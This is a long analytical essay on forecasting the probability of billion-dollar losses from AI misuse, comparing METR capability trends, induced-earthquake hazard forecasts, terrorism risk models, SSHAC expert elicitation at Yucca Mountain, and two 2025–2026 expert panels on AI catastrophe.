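METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of growth in AI capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, for 2019 to 2025.

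If source A's rate grew as fast as time horizons, the formula would put the number of billion-dollar losses in five years at about ten with the older doubling time and about 900 with the newer one. Neither is a sensible forecast, but the ninetyfold difference shows how strongly an exponential extrapolation depends on the doubling time.

METR's trend is a reliable description of its own tests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but the growth rate depends only on the doubling time. Even so, a doubling time 10% longer would reduce the 900 losses to about 350.

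Inferring attack rates from test results is harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons for other valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Models do worse when success is hard to check. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

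The length of tasks that AI can complete may also grow more slowly in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated task length at 80% success was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

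A gang's output depends partly on the steps that AI doesn't speed up. In a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8. If AI sped up half of a gang's work that much, but negotiating with victims and laundering money made up the other half and took as long as before, the gang could carry out only 1.3 times as many attacks. Even if AI did its half instantly, the number of attacks could at most double.

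But harm can also grow faster than capability. A small improvement in capability may enable people to attack who previously could not, which would raise the rate for that group from zero. This matters most for source C, biological attack, where the rate may be low because there are few skilled attackers. Without evidence about who the potential attackers are and what stops them, we cannot tell from the time horizon which of these effects is larger.

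Growth in reports is no better as a substitute, because it depends partly on where an editor chooses to search. The AI Incident Database listed 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026 and 148 for May to July. If that increase measured real growth, incidents would be doubling every 13 months, and source A's five-year probability would be 51%. Without the 15 entries that came from the editor's search of the Kosovo press, the doubling time is 20 months and the probability is 29%.

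If the number of recorded incidents doubles while the fraction of incidents that reaches the database rises from 10% to 15%, the true number of incidents has grown by only a third. A growth model fitted to the recorded counts, however elaborate, forecasts database entries. It forecasts harm only if the recorded fraction and the average harm per incident both stay the same.

Defences also affect the exceedance rate, because they change p. Suppose attempts at extortion double every year while improving defences cut the chance that an attempt causes a billion-dollar loss by 30% a year. The exceedance rate grows by 40% a year, and the five-year probability is 23%. If defences halved the chance every year, they would cancel the growth in attempts and leave the probability at 9.5%.

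Defenders may also take time to catch up. If a new AI capability raised source A's rate tenfold for one year, until companies repaired their systems, the five-year probability would be 24% even though the rate then returned to normal. An analyst who compared only the rates at the beginning and end of the window would miss the increase.

### Earthquakes that follow human activity

Seismologists have had to deal with an earthquake rate that people control. Oil and gas companies in the central United States dispose of wastewater by injecting it underground, which can set off earthquakes. The number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more grew rapidly from 2008 to 2015. A hazard map based on a long historical average would have missed most of this danger, so the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) issued one-year forecasts for 2016, 2017 and 2018.

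USGS's *2016 one-year seismic hazard forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* (2016) calculated earthquake rates from several recent periods and assumed that they would stay roughly the same for the coming year. Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2017), in *2017 One-year seismic-hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States*, compared that forecast with the earthquakes that followed. The 2016 forecast had identified five areas with more than a 1% chance of potentially damaging shaking in the year. All 21 of Oklahoma's earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, including all three of magnitude 5 or more, fell in the area of highest hazard. Two of the other areas, north Texas and north Arkansas, had no earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 or more.

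The 2017 forecast used lower rates because there had been fewer earthquakes in 2016 than in 2015, but they were still too high for Oklahoma. Brooks, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *The Performance of the USGS's 2017 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast*, compared the map with the public's reports of shaking and found that it had predicted too much shaking around Oklahoma and too little in Montana and Delaware, where unexpected earthquakes occurred. They still judged that the forecast worked well overall, with scores only slightly worse than the year before.

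Much of the same team then tested whether the decline could have been due to chance. In *Assessments of the Performance of the 2017 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast*, Brooks, Neely and colleagues (2019) simulated many years of shaking, assuming the 2017 model was right. A drop in performance like the real one seldom occurred. They concluded that companies had probably injected less wastewater, possibly because of regulation and economic pressure.

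These two conclusions are compatible, since a map can identify the dangerous places correctly and still overstate how dangerous they are. But a good ranking of places is not enough to calculate an exceedance probability, which also depends on how high the rate is.

A local rate can also rise while the overall rate falls. In *2018 one-year seismic hazard forecast for the central and eastern United States* (2018), Petersen, Mueller and colleagues report that earthquake rates had fallen for three years, especially where companies injected less fluid. Much of Oklahoma still had a hazard similar to that in seismically active parts of California, and some areas in the west-central part of the state became more active as industrial activity there increased. Similarly, the total rate of AI misuse could fall while one kind of attack became more common.

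These forecasts would have had much larger errors if they had covered more than one year. A five-year forecast made in 2008 from the rates of the time would have missed the increase, and one made in 2015 would have missed the decline. For source A, the growth rate also matters more over a longer window. Its one-year probability is 2.0% if the rate is constant and 2.8% if it doubles every year, but over five years these probabilities are 9.5% and 59%. An analyst who can't determine the growth rate could still publish a useful one-year probability and update it every year, but this would not help a government planning a laboratory or a stockpile that takes five years to build.

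Seismologists also know that wastewater injection drives the rate, and they can measure it because companies can report how much they inject. Brooks and colleagues suggested that future maps could improve by modelling how earthquake rates change from year to year. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent to injection volume would be the number of people seeking help with attacks, but AI companies' logs don't cover anyone who uses a downloaded model.

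### Events with a common cause

Independence, the other half of the fifth premise, can fail even if the analyst knows the average rate exactly. If someone leaked a powerful model without safeguards, extortionists, saboteurs and would-be poisoners could all start using it in the same week, and the rates of several sources would then rise together.

Suppose the expected number of catastrophic events in the window is 0.5. If the events are independent and the rate is known, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Now suppose all the danger comes from a leak that has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to five events on average. The expected number is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one event is at most 10%.

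| Outcome within the window | Independent events | Events only after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| At least one event | 39% | 10% |
| Three or more events | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| Expected number of events | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The common cause makes a window with no catastrophes much more likely, but it also makes a series of catastrophes six times as likely. For a government whose hospitals could cope with one catastrophe but not with three, the common cause is therefore more dangerous, even though it lowers the exceedance probability.

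The first effect always has the same direction. As the expected number of events rises, each extra one adds less to the chance of at least one, because some event is already likely. An analyst who averages the rate over all possible states of the world and then applies the Poisson formula will therefore overstate the exceedance probability or, at best, get it right. The same calculation can badly understate the chance of several events.

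The three-source model can include a leak in the same way. The expected number of billion-dollar losses from sources A and B together is 0.14 in five years, which gives a 13% probability of at least one. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a leak at the start of the window raises both rates tenfold. If the leak happens, the probability is 75%. Weighting the two cases gives 19%, while averaging the rates first would give 23%. The chance of two or more such losses is 4.9%, compared with 3.0% if the analyst averages the rates and treats events as independent.

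Clustering also changes what people should conclude from the first attack. When attacks are independent and their rate is known, one attack doesn't change the chance of another. But if attacks happen only after a leak, the first one means that a leak has occurred and that several more attacks are likely.

Seismologists avoid part of this problem by removing swarms and aftershocks from the catalogue. An analyst of misuse can do much the same by counting each gang's campaign as a single event. But attacks by unrelated gangs using the same leaked model are separate events, so they would still cluster. The analyst has to estimate the chance of a leak and calculate the sources' rates with and without one.

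### Attackers who respond to defences and forecasts

A leak makes attacks depend on a shared cause. Attackers can also respond to what defenders do, and may even read the defender's risk assessment before choosing a target.

The US Department of Homeland Security faced this objection after its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Those faults would spoil an earthquake model too. The review also raised the more basic question of how to model terrorists' behaviour.

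Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods developed for natural hazards and engineered systems are in general unjustified for terrorism. They were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between the two kinds of probability. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reads the ranking, avoids the top two because defenders may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may not work, and chooses the middle one, which makes the ranking wrong. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, the ranking becomes correct because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

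Attackers can also choose when to strike. Suppose an attack's chance of success changes daily and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Someone who attacks on the first day it exceeds 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. Someone who waits until it exceeds 90% attacks after ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The activity rate and the chance of success in the hazard integral both depend on the attacker's patience, so an analyst can't change one and assume the other stays the same.

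In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker doesn't need to see any forecast. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 whichever plan is used. If the attacker knows only these odds, B looks like the obvious choice, and so does protecting against B. But an attacker who can find out in advance whether B will work has a 40% chance of learning that it won't, and would then switch to A.

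Their figures give these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can learn before attacking | Defender protects only against B | Defender divides protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work. Brown and Cox recommend considering every state of knowledge the attacker might have and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. In this example, that means dividing the protection.

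The example casts more doubt on a ranking of targets than on an overall exceedance probability. The chance that the attacker chooses plan A ranges from 0 to 40%, but the chance that some attack succeeds ranges only from 60% to 72%, because some of the error cancels in the total when attackers switch between targets. Likewise, an extortionist choosing a victim would get a great deal of help from a published list of the least protected hospitals, but little from a published five-year probability of a billion-dollar loss somewhere in the country.

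However, past success rates can mislead even about the total. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, elite attackers carried out nearly all the type A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all the type B attacks. Overall, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, although B worked about twice as often as A within each group. A defender relying on the overall rates would strengthen protection against A, but blocking A would push both groups toward B, which works better for them. If AI gave ordinary attackers some of the skills of elite ones, historical averages that combine the two groups would become misleading in a similar way.

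Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the terrorists have. They are right about any particular fact, but the defender can still average over the facts that the attacker might discover, as in the example with plans A and B. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, so the disagreement is about whether defenders know enough about the research open to attackers to do it well.

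People who model terrorism for insurers had already offered a partial answer. Gordon Woo worked for Risk Management Solutions, a company that produces such models, so he had a commercial interest in the question. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, he distinguishes assessing risk from predicting the next attack. Seismologists can't say when or where California's next great earthquake will strike, but they can estimate the yearly chance of a given loss to a collection of buildings. Insurers need the same kind of estimate for terrorism.

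Woo also thinks a model can include adaptation. In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005), Woo argues that terrorists follow the path of least resistance, which makes their choices partly predictable. After the 1998 bombings of two US embassies, the US government strengthened or moved many others. Terrorists later scouted a relocated American post in Istanbul and left it alone because of its security. In November 2003, bombers instead hit the city's British consulate and the offices of the bank HSBC. Woo uses game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other's choices, to estimate how attacks shift as protection changes.

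He does not treat the largest attacks as a Poisson process either. He defines macroterrorism as an attack that causes more than a billion dollars of loss or 500 deaths. He assumes that security tightens after each successful attack and later relaxes. In his simplest model, successful attacks occur at rate U while security is relaxed and never while it is strict, and strict security relaxes at rate V. A cycle lasts 1/U + 1/V years on average, so the long-run attack rate is UV/(U + V).

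For example, if U is 0.2 a year and V is 0.5 a year, relaxed security lasts an average of five years before an attack and strict security lasts an average of two, so there is one attack every seven years on average. A Poisson process with that average rate gives a 51% chance of at least one attack in five years. Woo's model gives a 63% chance if security is relaxed at the start of the window and 44% if an attack has just happened. An analyst therefore needs to know the present state of security as well as the long-run rate.

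One attack can make others less likely or, as after a leak, more likely. Either pattern could apply to AI misuse. A billion-dollar extortion case might lead companies to repair the weakness the gang used, or it might show other gangs what they could do before the repairs were finished. Woo's argument that governments respond to spectacular attacks fits sabotage of national infrastructure better than fraud against thousands of small firms.

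Woo wrote in 2005 that an insurer reasonably confident of its estimate of terrorism risk might still find the risk of an extreme loss unacceptable without government support. He also expected estimates to improve as records of successful, failed and foiled attacks accumulated. But those records are less useful if attackers' abilities change while analysts are collecting the data. If an AI agent can cheaply test thousands of companies for weaknesses, attackers who used to guess which plan would work can find out beforehand, and the defender in Brown and Cox's example moves from the first row of the table to the last.

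## Rates supplied by expert judgement

When attackers change faster than records accumulate, an analyst who needs a rate has to ask experts to estimate it. Seismologists have done this for decades, because many faults have produced few or no large earthquakes since measurements began. In the 1980s, two major studies used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. According to a US Department of Energy presentation, their results had similar medians but very different means, and the difference came from how each study handled its experts rather than from any technical question.

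### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, however long they study it. If the die may be weighted, its odds are also uncertain, but a few hundred rolls would remove most of that doubt. Hadjian (2004), in *Earthquake Reliability of Structures*, calls the irreducible kind of unpredictability randomness and the reducible kind uncertainty.

For source C (biological attack), the Poisson formula accounts for randomness. An analyst who knew that the rate was exactly 0.01 a year still couldn't say whether an attack would occur in the next five years, only that the chance was 4.9%. Uncertainty about whether the rate is 0.01 or 0.1 comes instead from a lack of knowledge. Hadjian calls separating randomness from lack of knowledge "an art more than a science", and for misuse the separation depends partly on what the observer knows. Whether a particular group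 attempts an attack next year may look like chance to an outside analyst but not to an informer inside the group.

Seismologists represent lack of knowledge with a logic tree, which Kulkarni and colleagues proposed in 1984, according to OpenQuake's *Logic trees*. Each fork in the tree is a question that the evidence leaves open, such as the activity rate of a fault, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. The analyst runs the whole hazard calculation once for every path through the tree and multiplies the weights of its branches to get the path's weight. For example, two possible activity rates and three possible tail exponents give six paths. A path through a rate with a weight of 0.6 and an exponent with a weight of 0.3 has a weight of 0.18. The six weighted results show how much the hazard estimate depends on the unknown rate and exponent.

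### Four possible rates for source C

Suppose experts on biological attacks can agree only on four possible rates, each ten times the one before, and weight them equally.

| Rate of source C, per year | Weight | Five-year probability from C | Share of the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 25% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 25% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 4.9% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 39% | 90% |

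The mean rate is 0.028 a year, and the top branch accounts for 90% of it. Averaging the probabilities in the third column gives an 11% chance of at least one billion-dollar biological attack in five years. Including sources A (criminal extortion) and B (state-backed sabotage) raises the chance of at least one billion-dollar loss to 23%. Three of the four branches give a total between 13% and 17%, and the top one gives 47%, so none is near 23%.

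Because the top branch matters so much, small changes to the tree can change the mean a lot. If the experts cut the top branch's weight to 5% and divided the rest equally among the other three, the mean would fall to 0.0085. If they added a branch of one attack a year with only 1% of the weight, the mean would rise by about a third. Adding a fifth branch at 0.00001 and keeping the weights equal would lower the mean to 0.022, even without any new evidence.

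The spacing of the branches also affects the mean rate. *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* explains that the branches and their weights together have to represent a continuous distribution, because the true rate could lie between the branches. A continuous distribution that gives equal probability to each tenfold step between 0.0001 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.014, half that of the four-branch tree.

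These problems relate to a dispute about what the weights mean. If they are probabilities, exactly one branch has to be right. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees meet this requirement, because rival models often overlap and all of them may be wrong. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that this is an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a model as "true". For source C, Musson's reply works well enough if each branch stands for a range of rates around its own, but it does not help if the experts have left out the right range.

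The tree's weights are also a prior, so evidence can update them. Three years without an attack would lower the top branch's weight only from 25% to 20% and the mean rate from 0.028 to 0.023. After 30 years without one, that weight would be below 2% and the mean rate about 0.005.

### Reporting the mean or the spread

Seismologists disagree about whether to report the mean or the percentiles of the hazard from a logic tree. Hadjian favours a single figure for design decisions. Engineers at nuclear plants sometimes state with 95% confidence that a structure's probability of failure is at most 5%. Hadjian shows that, when randomness and uncertainty are about equally large, this amounts to a failure probability of about 1%, which is easier to understand and use.

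The argument for the mean is strong. An analyst who gives each branch a 25% chance of being right should, to be consistent, put the chance of an attack at 11%. The median rate of the tree lies between 0.001 and 0.01, and an analyst who used it would ignore the branch that contributes most of the danger. Suppose a government would pay for a vaccine stockpile if the five-year probability from all three sources were above 20%. It would pay if it used the mean, 23%, but not if it used the median, which is between 13% and 17%.

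But the mean is also the figure that expert studies are most likely to disagree on, as they did in the 1980s, because it depends on the weight that a few people give to the worst case. Readers also need to see the separate branches, not just the mean, to know which research to fund. If research could rule out a rate near 0.1, source C's five-year probability would fall from 11% to 1.8%, whereas research to distinguish 0.0001 from 0.001 would barely change it.

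The mean also doesn't show how the outcome of one period changes the probability of an attack in the next. If source C were known to have an 11% chance of an attack in any five years, the chance of attacks in each of two successive periods would be 1.3%. In the four-branch tree it is 3.9%, because an attack in the first period would be evidence for the high rate. An analyst should therefore report the mean for decisions within a single period and publish the branches with it.

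### The SSHAC procedure

If a few weights can decide the answer, it matters who sets them and how. After the conflicting studies of the 1980s, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity-industry institute paid for a committee to recommend a better way of using experts. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) deliberated for four years and published its recommendations in 1997. The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

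In a SSHAC study, a small team must examine all the relevant data and models, including those its members dislike, and build a logic tree from them rather than poll experts. At the commonly used Level 3 (of four levels of effort), the team holds three workshops. The first covers the available data. At the second, scientists with rival theories defend them to the team, and at the third the team defends its own draft model. Independent reviewers follow the project from the beginning and must confirm in writing at the end that the team did its job. The report must contain enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation.

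The team aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it and its outer limits. It should leave out any interpretation it considers indefensible, rather than give it a small weight to please its supporters. Even a small weight can change the mean substantially, as when the branch of one attack a year raised source C's mean by a third with 1% of the weight.

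NRC also lists biases that distort experts' estimates. Experts tend to be overconfident, to stay close to the first number they hear, and to overrate events that are recent or make a good story. Organizers should warn them about these biases and ask for the reasons behind each judgement. They can also rescale early results so that nobody knows whether the hazard is coming out high or low. Experts on AI misuse would need the same precautions, since vivid incidents are in the news nearly every week.

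There is no quantitative test of whether a SSHAC study has succeeded. The NRC admits this and adds that nobody would need the study if such a test existed. Regulators instead gain confidence from the procedure and from the reviewers' approval. Both are good evidence that a team has considered the competing views fairly, but much weaker evidence that the resulting rate is right.

### Ten experts at Yucca Mountain

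The US government once planned to bury highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, in a region with several small, young volcanoes. A dike, which is a sheet of magma rising through a crack, could have cut through the repository. There was no record of such an event there, and the region had too few volcanoes to give a precise eruption rate even for the region as a whole. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, completed in 1996, reports the estimates of ten experts convened by the government. Coppersmith, a consultant who later co-wrote the NRC's guidelines, describes the analysis as one of the first uses of the SSHAC method.

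Each expert built a separate logic tree, with forks for which past eruptions to count, how far back to look, where new volcanoes would form, and how long the dikes would be. The analysts then divided the region into one-kilometre squares. As in Cornell's hazard integral, but with dikes in place of seismic waves, they multiplied each square's rate of new volcanic events by the chance that an event there would reach the repository, and added up the results.

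The experts' mean rates ranged from 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ a year, a factor of about 20. With the experts weighted equally, the overall mean was 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about once in 67 million years. The 90% range was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of about 90.

Disagreement between the experts accounted for only about a third of the variance. The rest came from each expert's own stated uncertainty, and the largest part of that, about 40%, came from having to estimate a rate from so few volcanoes. Expert judgement let the experts express this small-sample problem and combine it with the other sources of uncertainty, but did not remove it.

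Some of the experts' difficulties also arise in counting AI incidents. One expert thought that the number of undetected volcanic events could be anywhere from zero to four times the number observed, so the record might include only a fifth of all events. It was also unclear what counted as one event. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) includes one expert's table in which several volcanic cones of about the same age can count as one event or as separate ones. Depending on how the cones are grouped, the region's youngest volcanoes make up three to six events.

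The analysts tested whether the choice of experts mattered by drawing 1,000 imaginary panels at random from the ten. The results were stable, so the analysts concluded that repeating the process with other experts would probably not change the answer much. But because every panel was drawn from the same ten people, the test couldn't measure the effect of opinions that none of them held.

A better test began in 1999, when a magnetic survey suggested that there were more buried volcanoes than the experts had allowed for. The government convened a panel again in 2004 and drilled to find out. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried rock turned out to be too old to matter much. Even so, the new 90% range, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, was wider than the old one. The new data had led the experts to consider more kinds of model, which suggests that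 the 1996 range had been too narrow. The mean held up well, rising only slightly, and the median fell slightly.

Whether a range this wide is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator would accept a chance of up to one in 1,000 that a dike hits the repository within 10,000 years. The whole 1996 range meets that standard, since its upper end is about one in 2,000. The upper end of the later range is right at the limit.

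Engineers have since used SSHAC for other hazards. Coppersmith, Payne and Hackett's *Integrated Multisite SSHAC Level 3 Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Assessment* describes a study of volcanic hazards at Idaho National Laboratory and says the approach suits any natural hazard that is "uncertain and quantifiable". Bebbington's *New Frontiers in Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis* dates the study to 2021 to 2024. Volcanic hazards change little in three years, but at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about a thousandfold. NRC calls every SSHAC study a snapshot and recommends a small Level 1 study to check whether an old one needs replacing. For AI misuse, analysts would need these small studies most of the time. The Yucca Mountain panel could also ask for a buried volcano to be drilled and dated, but experts on AI misuse could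 request no comparable measurement of how many people are considering a biological attack.

### Two panels on AI catastrophes

Nobody appears to have run a full SSHAC study of AI misuse, but two large panels have estimated the chance of catastrophes from AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, but each expert rated only those within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of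 damage, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

If organizations and governments carry on as they are, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to misuse, was at 21.0%, which corresponds to a rate of 0.047 a year. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, both estimates fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

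The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict events and runs a regular panel on AI. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, it surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

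The probability of the event within a five-year window depends on both its total probability, 62%, and its timing. Experts thought that, if the event happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives a probability of about 15% for the window.

| | Delphi study | Forecasting panel |
|---|---|---|
| What the experts estimated | Harm from each of 24 risks | One AI-driven event of any kind |
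| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Damage | More than $100 billion | At least $100 billion |
| Intangible harm | Counts | Does not count |
| Average reported | Mean | Median |
| Probability over about five years | 21.5% for the highest risk | About 15% |

Using the Delphi risks as sources and adding up their rates would count some events more than once, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all the categories described the same few events, the total for the Delphi risks could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for a total and warn readers not to infer a high one.

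The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how far the panel's average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not a range for the true probability. At Yucca Mountain, most of the uncertainty was in the individual experts' own estimates, and an interval of this kind would have missed it.

### Why the two results differ

The Delphi figure is six percentage points higher than the forecasting panel's, although it should be lower. Its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times higher, its threshold for damage is practically the same, and it covers one category of risk instead of all AI-driven events. The dates explain little of the difference, since the Delphi window ends in the autumn of 2030 and the panel's ends perhaps a year later.

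The difference between a mean and a median may be part of the explanation. If five experts answered 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 50%, their median would be 15% and their mean 21%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level, and that kind of disagreement pulls a mean upward. This could account for the full six-point difference, but not easily for the effect of the stricter threshold, which should have pushed the Delphi figure well below 15%.

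Accumulated harm may explain more. The forecasting panel considered a single event, as is standard for an exceedance probability, while the Delphi experts considered all the harm from a risk over five years. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic level at 10 billion dollars, then raised it to 100 billion because some risks already cost more than 10 billion each year. Even 100 billion may be too low to exclude ordinary losses. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people reported nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years of such losses would total about 105 billion dollars without any single disaster. Much of this crime has nothing to do with AI, and an expert who counted all of it would have put the probability close to 100%. Most of the Delphi experts therefore probably did not count it all, but a minority who did could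 have raised the mean considerably.

Intangible harm could have had a similar effect. It matters a great deal for the concentration of power, to which the Delphi experts gave 18.0%, and probably less for weapons and cyberattacks. Each expert gave one set of percentages covering ten kinds of harm, so nobody can separate deaths and financial losses from the rest.

The form of the question may also have affected the answers. Someone who feels obliged to put a few of their 100 points in each of the five levels will give even an extremely unlikely catastrophe several per cent, which may be one reason why no risk fell below 5%. A person with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give the top level 20%. The experts did not simply do this, since their average severity ratings for the worst risks were well above the middle of the scale.

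Together, these differences could plausibly explain why the panels disagree, but the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. For an exceedance estimate, the forecasting panel's question is the better one to follow because it concerns one event with a measurable threshold.

Neither panel estimated the rate of misuse separately. The Delphi category of weapons and cyberattacks covers both governments' autonomous weapons and lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. The forecasters most often expected a major event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They placed deliberate weaponization by people in a lower tier, along with transport accidents. A 15% chance over five years corresponds to about 0.03 events a year. The misuse rate is then below 0.002 a year if misuse causes 5% of such events, and about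 0.016 if it causes half. Source C began to change the total at a rate of roughly 0.01, and the panel's answers are compatible with rates above and below that.

### The forecasters' record

Saeri and colleagues chose experts for their knowledge of AI risks rather than for a record of accurate forecasts, and they acknowledge that this may have made the probabilities less reliable. In earlier long-range studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The researchers invited 826 experts, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about its dangers.

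The forecasting panel is unusual in that its superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts. But superforecasters have a poor record on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

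The benchmark questions were about what AI can do, so the results do not show that forecasts of harm are too low. Someone who underestimates the next model may still overestimate the number of people who will use it to kill. However, the forecasters in the 2026 panel think that faster progress means more danger. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For cybercrime losses in 2031, the same experts expected 46 billion dollars with slow progress and 70 billion with rapid progress. If they gave rapid progress too little weight, then by their own reasoning their overall estimates of harm are too low, by a modest amount for cybercrime and possibly by a large factor for the worst catastrophes.

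Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that come up often enough to score. A good record on elections or company revenues is some evidence of careful thinking, but much weaker evidence that someone can tell a yearly rate of 0.001 from one of 0.01.

### Asking about steps or outcomes

The experts on both panels estimated the outcome directly. The experts at Yucca Mountain instead estimated inputs to a calculation, such as the number of past eruptions and the length of dikes, and the analysts combined them. Existing models of cyber attacks mostly use the second approach, with people or language models estimating individual steps, while forecasters of biological risk often estimate the outcome directly.

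The best reason to ask experts about steps is that evidence may exist for some of them. Suppose experts think people attempt a major biological attack either once a year or once in ten years, and that either 1% or 10% of attempts succeed. With equal weights, the mean rate of successful attacks is 0.030 a year. Three years without a successful attack would lower it only to 0.026. But if investigators could be sure that nobody had attempted an attack in those three years, the mean would fall to 0.0086, because a rate of one attempt a year would then be unlikely. To use that evidence to revise a direct estimate of the outcome, experts would first have to break the estimate into steps. Investigators would miss some attempts, so the mean would fall by less than this.

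Narrow questions also make disagreements easier to find. Two experts who put the probability of the outcome at 5% and 40% may have different attacks in mind. If both estimate how often a group with laboratory training would fail to grow a pathogen, they are at least answering the same question, and a critic can see which answer most affects the result.

Errors in the steps accumulate, however. If each of five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. If the same overconfidence makes all five too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 32. A direct estimate that was usually within a factor of ten would be less accurate than the product in the first case and more accurate in the second.

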